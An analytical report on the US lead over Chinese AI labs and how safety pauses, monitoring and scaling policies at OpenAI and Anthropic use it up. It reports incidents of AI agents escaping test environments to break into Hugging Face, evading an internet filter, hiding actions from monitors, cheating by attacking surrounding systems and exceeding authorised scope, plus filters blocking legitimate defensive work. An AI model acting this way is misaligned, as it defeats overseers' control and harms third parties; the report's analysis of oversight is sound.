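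Developers can also train their models to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly for this reason. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested. Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI wrote and keeps private. A developer can also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them.

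Both biases make the American lead look shorter than it is. But an average can hide a field in which the lead is much smaller, and ChinaTalk thinks agentic coding is one. In agentic coding, a model plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps without a person guiding each one. Recursive self-improvement relies on this skill, so a small gap here would matter more than one in, say, translation.

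Some evidence suggests the gap is small. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said it matched the agentic abilities of models like Opus 4.8 and had won praise from prominent people in Silicon Valley. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists several leaderboards on which GLM-5.2 did well. It came second to Claude Fable 5 in a ranking where people voted on web development tasks. On PostTrainBench, where an AI agent has to improve four language models by training them further, it scored 34.3%, against 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Fable 5.

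On PortBench, by contrast, Opus 4.8 is almost 20 points ahead. This result deserves more weight, because developers can't prepare for a private test and votes on web pages may reward good-looking design. But PortBench covers only one kind of programming, and the size of the coding gap is still unsettled. Anyone planning a slowdown around the seven-month average lead should allow for a smaller lead in coding, the skill that speeds up AI research.

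### What officials and executives say

David Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to a podcast episode on Chinese AI by the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Amodei's range was six to 12 months. Both ranges are compatible with the measurements, which put the lead at six or seven months for public models and eight or nine when unreleased ones are included. The lead rarely exceeds 12 months. Amodei also knows what Anthropic has not released, while outside testers have to guess.

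Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind". None of these measurements supports that. Huang also wants to sell more chips to China, arguing that its developers should keep using American technology.

Sacks and Amodei drew very different conclusions from similar estimates of the American lead. Sacks said that "every month counts", which suggests that the United States can't spare any of it, while Amodei would use some of it to slow down. Measuring the lead more accurately wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is over how much of it the country needs to keep.

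### Sixteen times the computing power

The American lead is much larger in computing power than in test scores, and computing power is a better guide to how fast labs can advance from here. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top US labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. The estimate counts chips that Chinese labs rent in other countries.

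Other published ratios measure different things. 80,000 Hours gives 16 as the ratio for the two countries as a whole, but Parrack's figure for that is about nine. 80,000 Hours also says that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That ratio is much higher than the ratio of what each country can use, because China gets so many American chips through purchase, rental and smuggling. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

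IFP also converts its ratio into time. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, it estimates that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, so each doubling adds about the same lead. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each one worth a little over three months. A nine-fold advantage would then be worth about ten months, so even a large disagreement about chips makes a fairly small difference to the expected lead.

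Chinese labs are only about half as far behind as IFP's calculation suggests they should be, mainly because of drafting. The calculation may also overstate the American advantage in research. Labs use chips to develop models and to run them for customers, and American labs have far more customers. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has monthly users. If American labs use a bigger share of their chips to serve customers than Chinese labs do, their advantage in chips for training and experiments is less than 16 to 1.

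### How much lead would be enough?

Nobody in Washington could tell Qian what lead would suffice, so she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", a standard no lead can ever meet. Several people told her that the US would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead, but without a target nobody can tell when it is far enough ahead. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

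How much lead is enough depends on what the lead is for. Someone who fears only that China will overtake American labs needs a lead above zero, plus a margin for error. If estimates of the lead range from four to nine months, a cautious official would plan on four, and any lead beyond that would go unused. Better measurement could therefore free up time for safety without widening the lead.

AISI warns that a shorter gap gives cybersecurity defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, The Decoder reports. On this view, a lead is long enough if companies can use the strongest American models to find and fix the flaws in their software before anyone can download an equally strong open-weight model. Defenders can't rely on an open-weight model's safeguards, because users who run the model themselves can remove them. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 never refused to help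 on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test them.

A month of lead also represents a bigger gap in ability when models improve faster. At the current rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. At 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without the step-by-step reasoning introduced with OpenAI's o1, it would equal 3.5. If recursive self-improvement speeds up progress, the US would need fewer months of lead to keep the same advantage in ability, but a hospital would still need as much time as before to update its computers.

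### Are talent, electricity and data signs of catching up?

Qian believes the answer is missing partly for psychological reasons. Many people in Washington are still shocked by DeepSeek's R1, and when benchmarks show China behind, they look for an advantage that benchmarks don't capture. She examines six possible advantages. Three are inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data), and three come after the models are built (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and wide adoption). In her view, people mistake plans for achievements and resources for capabilities, and much of what they cite has little effect on who builds the best models.

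Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although stories about talent often feature well-known researchers who returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs pay, and they have fewer chips for experiments. However, the study followed only people who had already moved to the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work. That could matter a great deal over ten years, but it is unlikely to change much during a slowdown of a few months.

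Her argument about electricity rests mainly on China's shortage of chips. She adds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that China generates less per person than the US. The second point is weak, because a data centre needs spare power nearby, which a national average per person doesn't measure.

She is more convincing when she argues that state surveillance gives Chinese labs less of a data advantage than people assume. Labs in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet, where Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the content. Platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Raw surveillance data is of little use in post-training, and the Chinese industry that supplies specialised post-training data is at a very early stage.

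### The case that model scores matter less

A critic could accept all this and reply that Qian is measuring the wrong thing, because a country gets richer or stronger by using AI and may not need the best model. Anthropic itself says that democracies must lead in deployment as well as development. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. If a model six months behind can do most of the useful work, a country with more factories to put it in might gain more than the country that built the best model.

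Chinese progress on chips could strengthen this case. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, thinks Chinese success with domestic hardware casts doubt on whether American supremacy can last. If China could make enough good chips of its own, the 16-to-1 ratio would shrink and Washington would lose its main way of holding Chinese labs back.

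So far the evidence is mixed on adoption and poor on chips. Chinese models are popular in many countries, including the United States, because anyone can download them free. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and Lea himself thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Revenue understates the use of free models, so the Chinese companies' share of use is probably higher than their share of revenue. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip at 2 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin when running a finished model. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory.

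Even if adoption matters most, the United States could still slow down. American companies could keep putting today's models to work while labs took longer over the next ones, and the country would lose little of what the critic cares about. The objection is stronger in another version Qian describes, in which America is ahead only at the frontier and that lead has to make up for Chinese strength everywhere else. In that case each lost month would hurt, but how much depends on how much manufacturing strength a month's lead in AI can offset, which benchmarks don't measure. The length of the slowdown matters too. China can't build a competitive chip industry in six months but might over several years, so a lead that was enough at the start of a long slowdown could be too small by the end.

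## How much of the lead does safety work use up?

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training or releases for safety reasons several times in 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, which is the longest training delay with a published length and about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Labs usually announce how long their delays last, but they disclose much less about the money, staff and computing power they devote to safety.

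### Money, staff and computing power

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post that announced the company's first training pause, mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security measures but gives no sum. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, the Chinese financial journalist 刘 (2026) cites reported OpenAI revenue of $6.7 billion for the three months to June. Even the higher estimate is about 0.2% of that. The full cost was certainly higher, because the estimate excludes salaries, the new security systems and any chips that sat idle during the pauses. Still, money doesn't seem to limit safety work at a company of this size.

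Information about staff is just as patchy. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic staff moved from making models more capable to safety work, ahead of the other hundred. We can't tell from these numbers what share of Anthropic's capabilities researchers moved. OpenAI also shifted resources to safety in August, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It had earlier disbanded safety-focused teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

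The best figure for how much computing power safety work uses is for monitoring. Since August, OpenAI has run detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models while they work with tools, and other AI models investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so the added computing power is a smaller share of the company's total. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by late 2026. If OpenAI monitored all of its post-training, the monitors would need computing power equal to roughly 11% of its total.

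We can also convert computing power into time, using the Institute for Progress's estimate that each doubling is worth a little over three months of lead. A lab that gives up a tenth of its computing power then falls back by about two weeks, and one that gives up a fifth falls back by about a month. The loss happens only once, because the lab then goes on progressing at its old speed. The conversion is crude and assumes that past trends hold for a single lab, but it suggests that a lab could give a large share of its chips to safety and lose about as much lead as it would from one medium-length pause.

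In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received that much. Using the same conversion from computing power to lead time, keeping the promise would have used up at most about a month of OpenAI's lead, and less as the company bought more chips.

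### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the test and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and restored this access one workload at a time.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this part of post-training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

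OpenAI had another reason besides the attack. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, its next model, might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Fortune reported that OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quoted Altman as saying that progress had become extremely rapid and that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety.

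The disruption probably lasted longer than two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying that "we are very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in September. But 刘 reported that Altman said the pause would affect more distant releases and that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon. Customers might therefore not have noticed any effect for months.

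The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. An internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it got around a weak internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task didn't allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were supposed to pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false.

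This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, and covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training environments off from the internet.

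Two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, separately found weaknesses during a pilot review. One was an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not checked the fixes. OpenAI itself decided that training was safe enough to resume.

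OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named it as a model the company was holding back and gave no new release date. Because only the release was delayed, OpenAI was free to keep developing later models.

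### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay was also to a release, when it kept Mythos from general release for about four months. That is more than half of a seven-month lead, if we measure the lead by public release dates. Amodei later wrote on X that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by Tech Trenches). But Anthropic had the model during the delay, so the loss was mostly commercial.

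In mid-August Anthropic seemed less worried than OpenAI. It said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic kept developing its models while pausing certain kinds of practice, but the second makes the contrast with OpenAI less sharp than it first looked.

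The pretraining delay announced on 30 November goes further, because it postpones the start of a new model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had reached.

Anthropic announced two narrower delays at the same time. It put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it postponed full internal use of one advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The delay to internal use could matter more in a race, because a model that staff can't fully use can't do much to speed up their research.

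### Waits that recur with every model

Anthropic waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one. This delay is different because it recurs with each new frontier model. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. That is a fair worry, since a better way to make a model follow instructions can also make the model more useful.

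Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. People would have time to study a new model before it helped build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Amodei's announcement.

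The table compares these periods with the low, middle and high estimates of the lead, on the assumption that each day of delay shortens the lead by a day.

| Delay | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| 14 days (OpenAI, August; Anthropic's wait) | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's pretraining) | 34% | 20% | 15% |
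| 60 days (proposed minimum wait) | 49% | 28% | 22% |
| 90 days (proposed maximum wait, before any extension) | 74% | 42% | 33% |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 12% of a seven-month lead. None of the delays labs have made to their training would use up even a four-month lead.

The recurring waits seem to use up much more of the lead. Three 14-day waits add up to as much time as Anthropic's pretraining delay. Waits of 90 days per model would use up a seven-month lead by the third model, and waits of 60 days would use it up by the fourth. If the waits really shortened the lead by that much, Congress could hardly adopt Amodei's proposal without letting China catch up.

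But a lab doesn't stand still during the wait. Its researchers keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. Suppose research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the lab does work that would have taken *w* / *g* days with the new model, so it loses

*w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

If each new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets a lab back about three days, a 60-day wait 12 days and a 90-day wait 18 days. Three 90-day waits would set it back 54 days, which is more than the six-week delay but only about a quarter of a seven-month lead. If each model doubled the speed of research, a single 90-day wait would set the lab back 45 days.

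The value of *g* is uncertain. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. Anthropic released several models in that year, so any single model probably less than doubled the pace. If AI comes to do nearly all the research, though, *g* could become very large, and the lab would lose almost the full length of the wait. The rule would slow a lab most when its models were speeding up research most, as intended. It would also use up the lead fastest at that point, if Chinese labs had similar models and no such rule.

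OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and again before release. It says the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but doesn't say by how much, so we can't include the delay in the table.

### Why a day of delay may cost less than a day of lead

A delay at one lab may not shorten the American lead, because the lead depends on whichever American lab has the best model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing for a training run it had put off. If Google's models are as good as Anthropic's, the six-week delay weakened Anthropic's position among American labs but didn't shorten the country's lead. A delay that the law imposed on every American lab could shorten it, because the lab with the best model would have to wait too.

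Labs also recover some of the lost time. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued research on a smaller scale, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all. A training run that starts in January can use what the company learned in November and December, and may have fewer faults that would interrupt it.

If American labs slow down, Chinese labs may slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American labs would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. As an illustration, if Chinese labs lost one day for every two that American labs lost, a six-week delay across the American industry would shorten the lead by three weeks.

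A lab that skips safety work may also lose time. OpenAI's two training pauses followed failures to contain its models, and it had earlier admitted that it should have responded sooner to such failures, Exame notes. Better isolation in June might have taken a few weeks of engineering and spared OpenAI some of the 25 days it later lost. Nobody can show that it would have, but it is misleading to count the pauses as time lost to caution, because they were partly the result of carelessness.

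Some of the delay attributed to safety may have had other causes. 刘 reports that online commenters suspect labs could start blaming safety when training runs go badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from one caused by a troubled run. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. If a lab did, its announced delay would overstate the time lost to safety, because the run would have been late anyway.

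### Which safety work does rivalry encourage?

Rivalry encourages spending on security, because a lab worried about its lead has a strong reason to stop competitors from stealing its models' weights. In 2025 OpenAI kept critical systems offline, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and let only approved staff discuss certain projects. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* gives fear of foreign competitors as the official reason, but adds that leaks and competition for staff between American companies may also have contributed.

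Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is replacing outside software with its own. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic described the pretraining delay in its prospectus as protection against theft of its weights. Amodei also mentioned alignment in his essay. A company interested only in winning might therefore also have delayed for some of the six weeks.

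Blocking distillation also protects the lead. A lab that catches users harvesting its model's answers to train their own models slows down the labs behind it and protects its sales. It can also use some of the same monitoring to look for criminals. Holding back a release helps too, because outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

These measures only partly overlap with safety. Disconnecting a training cluster from the internet makes it harder for a thief to break in and for a model to escape. But even a lab that guards its weights perfectly can have a model that deceives its users.

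Some alignment work pays for itself because customers want agents that do as they are told, so a company would want it even if it had no interest in safety. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the trouble with GPT-6.1 shows that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next.

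Other safeguards make the product worse for some users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A customer who runs into this may try a rival's model.

Amodei thinks that competition for staff also helps. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, those companies take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise these practices to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts talent. Either way, this works best for practices that a rival can copy easily, since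 few companies would postpone a model by six weeks to impress job applicants.

Rivalry most directly discourages labs from waiting, but it also discourages openness. thezvi argues that labs have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect. Giving evaluators this access also conflicts with the security measures, since each additional person with access could leak secrets. This is unfortunate, because embedded evaluators need not use up much of the lead.

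Long-term research is also vulnerable to competition. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT under pressure from Google and Anthropic. Researchers there must apply for computing power, and people close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got too little or none. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this and said that foundational research still took most of the company's computing power. The report covers long-term research in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety, but alignment research that won't improve the next model has to compete for the same chips.

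A lab can also give up safety to gain efficiency, which never appears as a delay. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a new design to make Astra more efficient, and that safety experts warned it could make people lose the ability to monitor how AI agents reason sooner. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on that reasoning, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is much easier to catch. If the experts are right, a lab would have to turn down an efficiency gain that its rivals could use to keep this protection, and do so again with every new model.

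## Do American labs fear China or each other?

A lab that slows down alone will usually fall behind another American company before a Chinese one, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, its six-week pretraining delay would use up half of that lead, compared with about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.

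If the American labs slow down together, none of them loses ground to another, and competition with China becomes the limit on how long they can do so. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided labs used it to advance alignment. All the measured estimates of the American lead are shorter than a year. By his reasoning, an agreement among American labs would not provide the time he wants unless the lead grew or Chinese labs slowed down too.

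If Google overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic loses customers, but Amodei fears that if China overtakes the United States, democracies could lose their military security. A lab may therefore accept a greater risk of losing to an American rival in order to be safer. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity toward its rival, so a leader with a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.5 is as cautious as one with a four-month lead and an enmity of 1.

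### What rivals did while Anthropic waited

While Anthropic held back in the autumn of 2026, Google released its four Gemini 4 models. OpenAI, which was having safety trouble of its own, had resumed training but was still withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Google was therefore better placed than OpenAI to gain from Anthropic's delay.

Anthropic also had new products to sell. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. A lab loses fewer customers by holding back its next model if it has just released one, but it loses more later, when the following model arrives late. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the first technical staff Anthropic moved to safety came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which train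 and run its models.

Elon Musk has interests on both sides of the American slowdown debate. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), a Chinese commentary that portrays the debate as a trap for China, points out that Musk's xAI would have time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. But Musk also earns money from Anthropic's growth. In May, Anthropic took the entire capacity of Colossus One, a data centre owned by his company SpaceX, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

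The autumn was a fairly easy test for Anthropic. It waited for a few weeks, while new models were on the market and OpenAI was also holding a model back. We don't yet know whether Anthropic would wait as long if a rival were about to overtake it.

### Competitors in the labs' safety policies

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment and added an appendix of promises that depend on what its competitors do.

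Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points this out. The post acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

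The most important promise in the appendix applies when Anthropic is in the lead. It takes effect if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay both training and releases until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has "a significant lead". The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months.

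Anthropic's document doesn't name China either. A competitor can be any relevant AI developer, and its closest reference to China is a recommendation that labs protect their models against users and thieves "backed by top-tier states".

One way to meet the threshold in the first condition is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, with the automation of research as a plausible main cause. Anthropic means that models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two, which is a higher bar than doubling each researcher's output. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was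 uncertain about this.

The first condition may therefore hold, if the future models Anthropic has in mind will be built soon, but the second almost certainly doesn't. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that OpenAI and Google won't soon build a highly capable model too. One American competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, so the promise wouldn't apply even if China had no AI industry.

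China could matter more to another promise in the appendix. If every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it does. If OpenAI and Google met that standard but a Chinese lab that would "soon" have such a model did not, the promise would not bind Anthropic. It isn't clear whether a lab seven months behind would count.

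These promises set a minimum. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps the promise about a significant lead and adds no mention of China. Anthropic's six-week delay probably went beyond what the policy required.

The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, it must compare its precautions with theirs in a published risk report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees its mission, must both approve.

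GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit crossing one. In November, nine days before its shares began trading, it admitted that it had. The looser policy may have made this admission easier, but the admission also had weaker consequences.

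OpenAI's provision, by contrast, allows the company to lower its own standard. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with Californian and European law, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

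This provision doesn't name China, but a Chinese company could easily trigger it. It applies if someone has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. An open-weight model from a Chinese lab several months behind could therefore give OpenAI grounds to relax its rules, even if Google and Anthropic, which are much closer, gave it none. In practice OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

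### Revenue, computing power and shareholders

Labs have promised to buy huge amounts of computing power, and they need fast-growing revenue to pay for it. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud technology. That averages more than $10 billion a year, or over a fifth of the $47 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course to earn as of May 2026. Forecasts for 2028 put its revenue about four times higher, at $190 billion to $200 billion. Delaying a model postpones some of that growth, but the company still has to pay for the computing power.

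OpenAI has similar commitments. Its Stargate programme, announced in 2025, aims to spend $500 billion on data centres in four years, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for one site in Ohio. Cloud companies have built for OpenAI expecting it to keep buying. If OpenAI slowed down on its own, it might have to justify the decision to lenders and suppliers as well as customers.

Huxiu also argues that a shared slowdown could improve the labs' finances. Each lab would have longer to earn money from its existing models before paying to train the next, and could use more of its chips to serve customers. A slowdown is attractive only if the other labs join in, since a lab that slows down alone will lose sales to those that continue.

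Once a lab lists on the stock market, it must also satisfy public shareholders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worries that public ownership will push Anthropic to protect its competitive advantage with more aggressive development. Anthropic has some protection from this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. Its founders also warned investors in a letter that developing AI safely might require slower growth in capabilities, especially when AI itself was speeding up that growth, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

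*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading when Amodei announced the delay, after dipping below their $83 listing price the week before. This is weak evidence that investors like caution. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors knew about much of the cost, and one morning's trading can have many causes.

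The company's value had swung much more for other reasons. It reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and then fell to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, during a wider sell-off in AI shares. Investors might also react very differently to a six-month delay, or to one that visibly sent customers to Google.

### Can free Chinese models take the money that pays for safety?

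Chinese labs can affect American ones without overtaking them. A business can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own or rented computers without paying the developer. If that free model is good enough for a task, an American lab can charge only for what its own model does better. When the American lab holds back its next model, free models have more time to catch up with the one it already sells, and customers have less reason to pay for that model.

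The direct costs of safety work are small compared with a frontier lab's revenue, so lower revenue wouldn't necessarily mean less of it. The main effect would be on computing power, because a lab that could afford fewer chips would have to choose more often between safety experiments and training. Nervous investors might also resist another delay.

Safeguards could also drive some customers to Chinese models. If OpenAI's filters keep blocking a security company's legitimate requests, the company might find Google's or Anthropic's filters just as strict. It could instead run a Chinese open-weight model and remove the safeguards. OpenAI's closest competitor for this customer may therefore be the Chinese model.

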